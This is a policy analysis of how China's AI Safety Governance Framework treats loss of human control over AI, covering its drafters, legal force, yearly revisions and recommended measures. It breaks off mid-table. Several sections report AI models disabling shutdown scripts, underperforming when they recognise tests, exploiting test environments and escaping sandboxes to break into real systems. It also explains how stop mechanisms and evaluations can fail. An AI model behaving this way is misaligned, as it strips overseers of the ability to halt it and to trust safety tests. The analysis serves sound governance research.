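# Loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, and what Chinese developers have done about it

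## Who writes China's AI safety documents and what force they have

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (人工智能安全治理框架) is a set of official guidelines on AI risks and how to reduce them. The country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. All three versions cover risks ranging from leaks of personal data to AI's effects on society. They also warn of what researchers call loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

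The framework is not binding. Its warnings change what a company such as DeepSeek or Alibaba does only if a law or regulator requires the company to act on them, or the company chooses to. How likely that is depends partly on who wrote the framework and where it ranks among Chinese rules.

### The bodies behind the framework

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards agency, and the title page of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) names it as National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC. Its political direction, however, comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online services, data and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, ranks the CAC above every other Chinese regulator in that field and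 describes TC260 simply as an organisation under it.

They also place a third body, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT-CC), under the CAC. It played the leading role in version 2.0. According to the CAC's announcement (in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*), CNCERT-CC organised the AI institutions, research institutes and companies that wrote the text. Sheehan and Singer say the acknowledgements include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

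The named drafters changed for version 3.0. Xinhua's official notice of the release, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists TC260 as organiser and names two drafters, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre. It does not mention CNCERT-CC, but it gives examples rather than a full list, so CNCERT-CC may well have taken part. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, puts the total at 26 institutes, universities and companies.

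Companies also help write more detailed documents related to the framework. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI applications, lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, among its drafters. Geopolitechs says such a process is meant to make the result practical and acceptable to industry. A company that helped draft a measure presumably thinks it feasible and cannot later claim not to have known about it. But the company also had the chance to soften whatever it disliked, and taking part did not commit it to anything.

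### From law down to guidance

A Chinese AI developer meets six main kinds of document, here from the strongest to the weakest.

| Document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental regulation | The CAC and other ministries, often jointly | Binding, within the powers that the law gives them | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) |
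| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State standards authorities | Binding | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract makes compliance a condition | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |
| TC260 technical document or practice guide | TC260 or its secretariat | Advice | Draft guide to AI applications (January 2026) |
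| Framework | TC260, with the CAC's guidance | Advice, at the level of risks and general measures | Versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 |

China's Standardization Law separates the mandatory standards in the table, which everyone must follow, from the recommended ones, which the state only encourages people to use. The letter after the slash in a standard's code shows which kind it is, so a newspaper report that China has "issued a standard" doesn't establish whether anyone must comply. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters, the article's source, that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

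In practice, a regulator can blur the legal distinction between voluntary and mandatory standards by making a voluntary one a condition of entering the market. The clearest case is GB/T 45654, the standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. It calls for developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it at least once a month. Companies may legally ignore the standard, but they must complete a filing with the CAC before offering a chatbot to the public in China, and, as China Media Project points out, the model has to meet the CAC's standards to get through. A company that rejects the recommended standard must therefore stay out of the market or, at best, persuade the regulator that some other test is as good.

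A standard can also gain force when a regulation refers to it by name or when a customer, often a state body, writes it into a contract. Under the Standardization Law, a company that publicly declares which standard its product follows can face civil liability if the product falls short. Documents ranking below a national standard can also gain weight in these ways. The requirements now in GB/T 45654 began as a TC260 technical document in February 2024, and developers were using that document to prepare their filings well before it became a national standard.

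The framework ranks at the bottom in formal force. The CAC's announcement calls version 2.0 a technical document of TC260, which gives it the same formal status as the committee's other advisory texts, though it is far more general than most of them. Sheehan and Singer say it is not a binding regulatory document and compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman similarly describing version 3.0 as a text that sets out recommendations.

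Sheehan and Singer expect the Chinese system to turn the guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the American one, and they see this as the main difference between the two. OhmyNews describes the framework as leading to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and then to the routines of individual companies. That is a fair description of the design, but some provisions may not complete every step. The provisions on loss of control could easily fail to become national standards, while those on content labelling go all the way to company practice.

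The framework has a diplomatic use as well as a domestic one, so a warning in it is weaker evidence of regulatory intent than the same warning in a draft standard. Version 1.0 describes itself as a way of carrying out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, and each version has an official English translation. The foreign ministry cited version 3.0 the day after its release in 2026, in reply to questions about American warnings on AI, with talks between Xi and Trump coming up. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the framework is not mainly meant for foreign readers. They note that version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards, and that the CAC released version 2.0 at its yearly cybersecurity week, a domestic event, whereas China presented a different initiative at the United Nations meetings a week later. Version 3.0 also came out at the cybersecurity week.

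### One word for safety and security

The framework's Chinese title contains the word 安全 (*anquan*), which Chinese official documents use for both safety (preventing accidental harm to people) and security (protection against attackers or threats to the state). Translators therefore have to choose how to render it. TC260 used "Safety" in its English title, while China Daily (2024) called the same document a framework on AI "security". The industry's 2025 commitments, which Secrss (2025) printed in both languages, use 安全 once in the Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in the English one.

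The word 安全 also has a political meaning. The standard behind the filing tests lists 31 main risks, according to China Media Project, and the first are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Its researcher Alex Colville asked three models current in mid-2025 for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models returned stock statements about government policy and no programmes, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. A single question proves little about how such models behave in general, but it illustrates what a 安全 requirement looks like in a product once a regulator checks for it.

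Colville argues more broadly that Western observers have read too much agreement into Chinese pledges on AI safety. He has in mind Scott Singer, who saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers in the commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Ten of the 17 contributed to the standards that contain the political test questions, so Colville takes those standards as a guide to what the signatories meant by 安全. That inference seems too strong, since a company can use the word in one sense in a pledge and comply with a standard that uses it in another. But Colville and Singer differ less on China's priorities than this dispute suggests. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and is likely to remain so. They see loss of control as a newer, additional concern. Readers therefore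 cannot tell from the word 安全 alone whether a Chinese company's reported testing covered loss of control.

### What loss of control means in Chinese texts

The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), is just as loosely defined. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. Writers normally treated it as the opposite of control, so anything that fell short of their definition of control counted as 失控. The glossary finds two dimensions in the word. In one, a thing fails to work according to set rules or human wishes. In the other, humans lose the ability to operate and manage it.

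In its everyday sense, 失控 ("loss of control") is close to malfunction. A warehouse robot that drives into a shelf because of a faulty sensor is 失控, even if a worker can switch it off at once. In the strong sense, used in warnings about escape from human control, people try to direct or stop a system and fail, perhaps because it resists. Chinese has a more exact phrase for this strong sense, 脱离人类控制 ("breaking away from human control"). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses both expressions, and its uses of 失控 include the failure of a single robot in a group.

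Under the definition CISS proposes, either of the two dimensions is enough. An AI system is out of control if it does not operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. This is convenient for a glossary but rather too broad for judging a safety policy. A chatbot that invents a legal case meets the first condition, so a company could claim to be working on loss of control by reducing such errors. The glossary also records that the term appears in version 2.0 of the framework in connection with misuse by people. There, "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles refers to the risk that terrorists obtain it.

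The glossary draws a more useful analogy from international law, which has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, besides funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. The difference matters for AI agents, because a developer that sets an agent's goals and permissions may have overall control of it without directing the particular step in which it deletes a database. The strong sense of 失控 depends on whether people can still halt the agent at that step.

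Recent policy and industry texts mostly use the word loosely. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and, as The Standard reports, told developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. That could cover either sense. A November 2026 industry pact, whose initiators include Alibaba and ByteDance's Douyin, is closer to the everyday sense. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) describes the pact's concern as agents that go out of control through technical defects or outside attack. Neither cause fits very well with a system that works as built and evades its operators.

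### Five developers, and what would count as uptake

Much of the Chinese AI that foreign users know comes from five companies. Several of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering.
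- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI and has a stock-market listing in Hong Kong, makes the GLM models. Hugging Face, the model repository, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in to its own systems in July 2026, according to The Standard.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen family.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, with Kimi K3 as its flagship in autumn 2026.
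- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and Douyin, builds the Doubao assistant and sells access to its models through Volcano Engine.

A provision of the framework has been taken up when it has become a duty, a test or a visible practice at companies like these. The most direct sign is a law, regulation or mandatory standard that requires companies to keep a system under human control, though this doesn't show whether they comply. A required test is stronger evidence, because a developer must produce a result before it can launch or keep running a service. In both cases, the requirement must cover the same risk as the provision, so a compulsory test for banned political speech is no evidence about loss of control.

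The other signs come from the companies. One is a published test result, and a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis offers a workable rule for what counts as one. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the survey counted only a number or a substantive finding about a particular release, on matters such as harmful output, resistance to attempts to get round safeguards, or dangerous capabilities. It excluded general statements that a company trains safely or runs evaluations, as well as results for one model that were extended to smaller models in the same family. By that rule, nine large Chinese companies had published results for 31 of 857 releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those 31 had results out by launch day. SemiAnalysis stressed that a missing result does not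 prove a missing test, and warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because they name and count versions differently.

A company can also commit in advance to stop or delay a release under certain conditions, for instance if the model evades shutdown in testing. These conditions usually appear in a frontier safety framework, a published policy describing which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They are more useful when they name a test and a threshold, because outsiders can then check whether the company kept to them. Signing a voluntary pledge is a weaker commitment unless the pledge contains such a condition or the company acts on the pledge.

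The strongest evidence is that a developer postponed a launch, withheld weights or removed tools because of what a test found, since each of these means giving something up. The reason has to be on record, because companies also delay models when chips are short or a rival has just launched something better.

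## How the framework names loss of control in 2024, 2025 and 2026

TC260 has warned in every version of the framework that AI could escape human control, and it has changed the warning each year. The 2024 text covers the subject in one sentence about the future, at the end of a list of ethical problems. In 2025 the committee made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The 2026 text describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside computer systems.

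| Version | Where the warning stands | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Last item under ethical risks | AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control |
| 2.0 (15 September 2025) | A risk scenario and a new principle | A sudden leap in intelligence before the rest of the scenario; loss of control over weapons knowledge |
| 3.0 (14 September 2026) | Preface, principles, model flaws, cyberattacks by agents, derivative risks | Reported cases of models evading shutdown, tests and isolation; AI that speeds up its own improvement |

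TC260's choice of category for a risk matters in practice because the framework gives each category its own countermeasures. The developer is the obvious party to fix a fault in the model, but it is much harder to say who should act on a risk listed among AI's long-term effects on society.

### 2024: the last of the ethical risks

In version 1.0, TC260 divided AI risks into inherent risks, which lie in the technology (biased algorithms or poisoned training data, for example), and application risks, which arise when people use it. It sorted the application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" is the last of the three ethical risks, after discrimination and the upsetting of traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

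The passage is a single sentence that, in TC260's own English version, describes a risk of AI acquiring outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and attempting to seize control from humans. The Chinese wording seems somewhat more guarded than the English. In the Straits Times version of *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Reuters translates it as a possibility that "could not be ruled out" and describes AI as competing with humans for control rather than trying to seize it.

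The scenario fits its category badly. TC260 opens the chapter by tracing AI risks to technical flaws and to misuse, abuse and malicious use. An AI could copy itself and seek power without anyone misusing it, and if the cause is a technical flaw, the warning belongs with the inherent risks. The steps in the scenario also differ in whether they can be tested. A tester can give a model access to a server and see whether it copies itself there, but no accepted test can show that a model has become self-aware. The committee listed the two together, which makes the whole passage look more speculative than some of its parts are.

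Elsewhere in version 1.0, "loss of control" means malfunction. The framework lists it with degraded performance and interruptions as problems that improper use or outside attacks could cause in fields such as finance, energy and traffic. It is more specific about weapons, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It says developers should keep sensitive data in these fields out of training sets.

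Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* says version 1.0 gives substantial coverage to frontier AI risks, meaning those of the most capable models. That is fair for weapons and cyberattacks, but the committee did little more than mention escape from human control. Even that was new. According to Reuters, version 1.0 was the first time China explicitly raised a scenario of this kind.

### 2025: a leap in intelligence and a new principle

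In version 2.0, TC260 reorganised the list and added a third category, derivative risks, for AI's broader effects on society and the environment. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the category covers job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and ethical concerns such as bias and threats to education. This partly fixed the misfit in version 1.0, which had treated ethics simply as a matter of how people apply AI.

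In 2024 the committee did not explain why AI would start to gather resources and copy itself. In version 2.0, The Straits Times reports, this follows a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. If models improve in small steps, a developer can hope to catch a clumsy attempt at self-copying and tighten controls before a competent one. After a leap, there might be no clumsy attempt to catch. Testing would also be less useful, because a clean result for this year's model is little evidence that a far more capable one is safe.

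The committee also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Version 1.0 had four principles, none of which mentioned human control: being inclusive but prudent, responding quickly to risks, combining technology with management, and cooperating internationally. Since a principle applies to the whole framework, the new one gave TC260 a reason to raise human control in standards on subjects as different as chatbots and robots. It does not by itself require developers to do anything.

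Version 2.0 also has more on weapons. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), treat this as part of a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks than the first version offered. In 2024 TC260 had listed the weapons risk under misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. In version 2.0 this became the "loss of control" over weapons knowledge that the CISS glossary recorded. The same term now covered both a terrorist using a chatbot and an AI that escapes its operators, although the remedies differ. Filtering the training data may keep a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but it would not make the model accept a shutdown command.

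Commentary on the CAC's website interpreted the new principle as being about AI escaping human control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote there that the framework's core aim had moved from only preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily's (2025) report on his article quotes him as calling this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He saw the framework as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The Straits Times cites an expert commentary on the same website, possibly the same article, without naming its author. That commentary ties the principle to threats to human survival and development and mentions a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose".

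The CAC published this reading, so it was presumably content for developers to see the principle that way. Its publication does not show how much weight officials gave to the danger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. But the think tank ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. Similarly, an analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

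The think tank's ranking makes sense only while loss of control remains unlikely in the near term. But within a year of version 2.0, TC260 was saying that some of the behaviour involved had already happened.

### 2026: from a scenario to reported behaviour

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has moved over the past year from answering questions to performing tasks, which brings more capable automated cyberattacks and lets dangers in computer networks spread into the physical world. The committee considers it more far-reaching that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of this development will outrun human foresight and control.

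Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation. If the cycle runs fast enough, the people in charge may not have time to understand one system before the next arrives. The preface describes a process that could produce the leap that version 2.0 describes. TC260 treats this process as already visible but asks only for attention and vigilance.

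TC260 has also widened the first principle since 2024. In Version 1.0, it promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 wording adds risks to human survival and development. The same chapter of the 2026 version calls for active study of agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which Version 1.0 did not mention.

The fifth principle keeps its 2025 title. TC260's explanation of it now begins with preventing "prominent risks such as agents' behaviour going out of control" and ends with keeping AI under human control at all times. A year earlier, commentary on the CAC's website had explained the principle in terms of humanity's survival.

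The list of risks has changed more than the principles. Version 3.0's list of model flaws includes an item on behaviour that deviates from expectations, 2.1.1(d), which has no counterpart in version 1.0. TC260 warns that a model may break rules, take system privileges and outside resources without permission, and bypass security measures to complete a task or reach a goal. It may also deceive its evaluators, conceal its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. Version 1.0 also described AI gathering outside resources by itself, but alongside self-awareness and the pursuit of power. In the new item, the model breaks rules to complete a task, and this explanation does not depend on self-awareness.

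In a box on "unintended autonomous behaviour", TC260 gives examples that it attributes to industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script when a user told them to shut down, and carried on with their task. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a better assessment. Still others tried to raise their test scores by exploiting flaws in the test environment, and in doing so got out of isolation and broke into real systems outside.

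TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety evaluations. The second problem is particularly awkward for China because its emerging system, as The Standard notes, relies partly on security assessments and outside testing. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the regulator would learn little from a pass.

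The box names no models, developers or studies, so readers cannot judge how artificial the experiments were. In a shutdown test, for example, a model may have conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown, so if it keeps working, it is still following one of them. The break-ins are harder to dismiss as artificial because they resemble incidents that affected real organisations.

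China Review News Agency's *AI接連“越界” 失控風險引發科技業警覺* (2026), which draws on China Central Television, describes several incidents. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May 2026, during a test in which it was not supposed to have internet access. It guessed login credentials and, according to Google, stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations, and more than a thousand AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to the article, people used to associate loss of control with science fiction and theory, and such events have made it more concrete. The developers in these cases are American, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got round a British test sandbox in August, and TC260's phrase "individual models" could refer to American or Chinese models.

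The application risks include a separate section on agents. Most of the risks TC260 lists there are ordinary computer security problems: stolen or excessive permissions, poisoned tools, corrupted memory, and plans that go wrong because the agent misunderstood its instructions or an attacker hijacked its goal. People could stop most of these agents once they noticed the problem.

The section on cybersecurity comes closer to describing escape from control. TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task may overstep the rules, form the intention to attack by itself and carry out the attack, in severe cases causing large-scale incidents without warning. TC260 explains in a second box how this could happen. Developers give agents network access and let them run programs and change files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation and the live monitoring are too weak, the agent can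 act directly on faulty reasoning. According to the box, advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations by themselves, got past the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks. A filter that blocks malicious requests would not help against such an agent, because its user asked for nothing malicious.

The older warning is still listed under derivative risks, in section 2.3. TC260 introduces this category by listing AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and adds that AI might even break away from human control. In the Chinese text, derivative risks take up about two pages and application risks about six. This is a crude measure, but it suggests the drafters had more to say about agents, robots and cyberattacks than about the long-term scenario.

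### Xi Jinping and the regulator

Two months before version 3.0 came out, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", as The Straits Times reports. At a Politburo study session in January, he had warned only about future technologies in general. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by scholars, identifies the July speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Premier Li Qiang had already argued at the 2025 conference that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, but the idea carries more weight in China when the country's leader states it in public.

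According to the DigiChina commentary, neither Xi's speech nor other policy signals make it clear that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks is one possible hint, since it could reflect a fear that AI systems might behave unpredictably.

That hint seems rather weak, because "inherent" and "secondary" (or "derivative") are also TC260's names for categories of risk. In version 3.0 the inherent risks include models that deceive their evaluators, but also biased training data and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies. Xi's wording therefore suggests that the framework's vocabulary has reached the top of the government, but it doesn't show which of these risks he had in mind. The day after version 3.0 appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, used the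 same two terms when he called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat.

Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was more specific on 1 September, calling for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get round safety boundaries and attack real production systems outside, according to The Standard. This closely matches the break-ins in TC260's first box. The CAC guided the framework's drafting, and Wang's remarks came two weeks before its release. On 10 September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran a brief with a headline about the regulator flagging "loss-of-control" risks. Models had reportedly done everything on Wang's list by then, and none of it requires a model to seek power over humans.

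On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. A demand for better defences against AI attacks may therefore reflect officials' concern about foreign rivals as much as about models that escape their developers.

### Escape from control or misbehaving agents

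Public presentations of version 3.0 have focused more on agents that misbehave, a narrower subject than loss of control. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), AI law scholar Wen Yuheng says that the first version dealt with inherent and application risks, the second added derivative risks, and the third pays closer attention to agents, whose actions in computer networks now have physical effects. The official notice published by Xinhua refers to keeping AI safe and controllable but does not use the word 失控 ("loss of control").

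Three days after the release, China Central Television's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quoted staff of the two bodies named as drafters in the notice. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, wanted regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Neither mentioned the possibility of AI escaping human control in the broadcast remarks.

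TC260's more technical work has a similar emphasis. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which the committee identified 11 security threats to agents. Most are near-term operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The committee also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about losing human control.

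Brian Tse of Concordia AI tells Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in how they frame and rank them. His account seems more accurate than that of OhmyNews, which draws on the wider list of dangers in version 3.0 to argue that Americans fear technology that escapes human beings, while China fears technology that escapes the order of state and society. Political and social order do matter a great deal in the framework, but TC260's examples of models that disable a shutdown script or fool their testers would fit easily into an American discussion of AI safety.

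The strong sense of loss of control has therefore become more prominent in one respect, as TC260 now lists behaviour such as disabling a shutdown script among model flaws, which developers can test for and try to correct. A model that disables its shutdown script has escaped control in this sense even if it did so only to finish its task, because its motive makes little difference to the person trying to stop it. The idea of a contest between AI and humanity has become less prominent, and the fifth principle now begins with agents.

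This makes the warning more practical but also easier to dilute. "Agents' behaviour going out of control" can describe both an agent with excessive permissions that deletes the wrong files and a model that hides its abilities from evaluators. A company can deal with the first problem by restricting permissions and requiring a person to approve risky actions. Those measures would also limit the damage a deceptive model could do, but they would not reveal the deception.

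## What the framework asks developers to do about it

TC260's measures against loss of control range from filtering training data to a button that halts a system already in use. Most of those that concern escape from human control date from version 2.0 (2025). In the wording Sheehan and Singer quote, TC260 describes what "should" exist without naming who has to build it, so readers must infer the responsible party from the kind of measure and the stage at which it applies. The measures in the table below are TC260's, but the entries on who would act and what would prove that they had are largely inference.

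| Measure | Who would act | Stage | Evidence an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave weapons-related data out of training | Model developer | Before training | Filtering records, and specialists' questions to the finished model |
| Keep a way back to an earlier version | Model developer | Research and development | A rehearsed rollback |
| Check outside tools for vulnerabilities | Company that deploys the model | Deployment | Scan results and a list of repairs |
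| Human control at critical stages | Developer and deploying company | Design and operation | A list of actions that need approval, with a log of refusals |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | Whoever runs the system | Operation, in "extreme situations" | An unannounced stop drill |
| Safety assessment system | Regulators, outside testers and companies | Throughout | Test reports that a third party has checked |

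### Human control and the stop button

Human control is the first item in Version 2.0's appendix on trustworthy AI. TC260 says people should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages of an AI system. The phrase doesn't specify which stages are critical. For a coding agent, they might include deleting a database or installing software on a live server, but a company in a hurry could decide that neither qualifies. According to The Standard, the government's May 2026 policy on agents similarly provides that users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say.

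An approval log is rather weak evidence that people are in control, because someone who approves 500 requests a day probably reads few of them. An inspector would learn more by planting some harmful requests and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Approval also works only for actions that the agent submits, so it would not stop a model from breaking out of its test environment, as several did in 2026.

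Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for emergencies. On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker suspends trading automatically when prices fall past a set limit. The AI equivalent might cut off an agent that starts sending data to an unknown address. One-click control presumably lets a person do the same with a single command. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an expert commentary on version 2.0, considered its discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

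For either mechanism to work, someone or something must detect the problem and decide to stop the system, the command must reach every running copy, and the operator must confirm that all of them have stopped. In the shutdown cases that TC260 describes in version 3.0, the models altered or disabled the script that was meant to stop them, so the command had no effect. Engineers usually address this by putting the switch out of the agent's reach, for instance by cancelling its access keys at the cloud provider or cutting its network connection. A company could demonstrate that its switch works by ordering a stop in the middle of a task and then searching for processes, keys and copies that are still active. The drill would have to be unannounced, since TC260 warns that some models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

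The phrase "extreme situations" is vaguer than the mechanisms, because it leaves unclear whether the company or the regulator declares one and how bad things must get first. A company that loses money with every minute of downtime has a reason to wait before declaring one.

### Weapons data and safety assessment

In version 2.0, TC260 repeats its 2024 recommendation to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. This advice applies at the earliest stage of development and is clearly the model developer's responsibility. Checking compliance directly is difficult because developers rarely publish their training data and the datasets are too large for anyone to read. Specialists can instead question the finished model to test its knowledge of these weapons, without relying on the company's account of what it filtered.

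Filtering training data addresses only part of the danger that TC260 describes. According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 warns that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. A model that wasn't trained on any papers about nerve agents can still find one in a database and explain it. Preventing this requires controls on searches and answers that are maintained for as long as the service runs.

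TC260 also recommended in 2025 that China establish an AI safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer single this out as notable, but say that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere and that China lags behind America in evaluating frontier risks. The gap had not closed a year later, when Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre was still calling for regular professional testing.

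Li Yangchun, who described checks by the company, a third party and the regulator, also told China Central Television that testers should change the tests' content, scope and scenarios as the technology develops, and run emergency tests as well as scheduled ones. All three checks could miss loss of control if nobody includes it in the tests. Guardrail tests usually check whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model can pass them and still resist a shutdown command.

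Version 3.0 also has a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under official supervision. (These are different from the isolated computer environments, also called sandboxes, that some models have escaped from.) OhmyNews says the scheme has entry criteria for each field and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. The exemption could help with loss of control, since a developer has little reason to report that its model evaded a shutdown if the report will be used against it. Whether it helps would depend on how generous the exemption is and whether the developer has to share what it finds.

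### From roles to stages

In version 1.0, TC260 grouped its safety guidelines by who should follow them: developers, service providers and users (Mark, 2024, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*). In version 2.0, it regrouped them by stage: research and development, deployment, operation, and use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies should keep logs while a system is running.

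The new arrangement probably minimises gaps between stages, as SESEC says, but it also makes responsibility less obvious. Deploying an agent may involve the company that trained the model, a cloud provider and a customer who connects the agent to a payment system. If all three are told to secure deployment, each can assume that another has done it. TC260 seems aware of this, because one of the principles in version 3.0 calls for clear and separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. The guidelines are still arranged by stage, and about two of the nine pages in the Chinese text cover model research and development.

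Version rollback is the most useful of the reported measures for model developers in dealing with loss of control. Suppose a company updates its agent and the new version starts hiding its mistakes. If the company has kept the old version and practised the switch, it can replace the new one within minutes. This works only if the company notices the change, the old version doesn't have the same fault, and the agent runs on computers the company controls.

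### How the grading scheme works

TC260 doesn't expect every system to have every safeguard. Version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme for grading their risks by three factors, which version 3.0 keeps.

The assessor first considers the system's level of intelligence (roughly how capable it is), its application, and its scale, meaning how widely people use it. The application matters because a wrong answer is more serious in a hospital than in a video game. The assessor then assigns one of five risk levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Finally, the company or regulator chooses safeguards to match the level. TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt the scheme to their own fields, and it has begun work on a separate grading standard.

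Combining the three factors into one level is the difficult part. SESEC's summary gives no formula for it, and Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". A hypothetical coding agent shows why the missing formula matters. The agent, its scores and the two ways of combining them were made up for this report and do not come from TC260.

At first, 40 programmers at one company use the agent. It can work alone for several hours, but it only proposes changes to internal software, and a programmer approves each one. A year later, the same model has 300,000 users. It now installs changes directly on customers' live systems, including some in hospitals, and nobody approves the changes first. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 5, matching the five levels.

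| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | 3 | 3 |
| Nature of the application | 2 | 4 |
| Scale | 1 | 5 |
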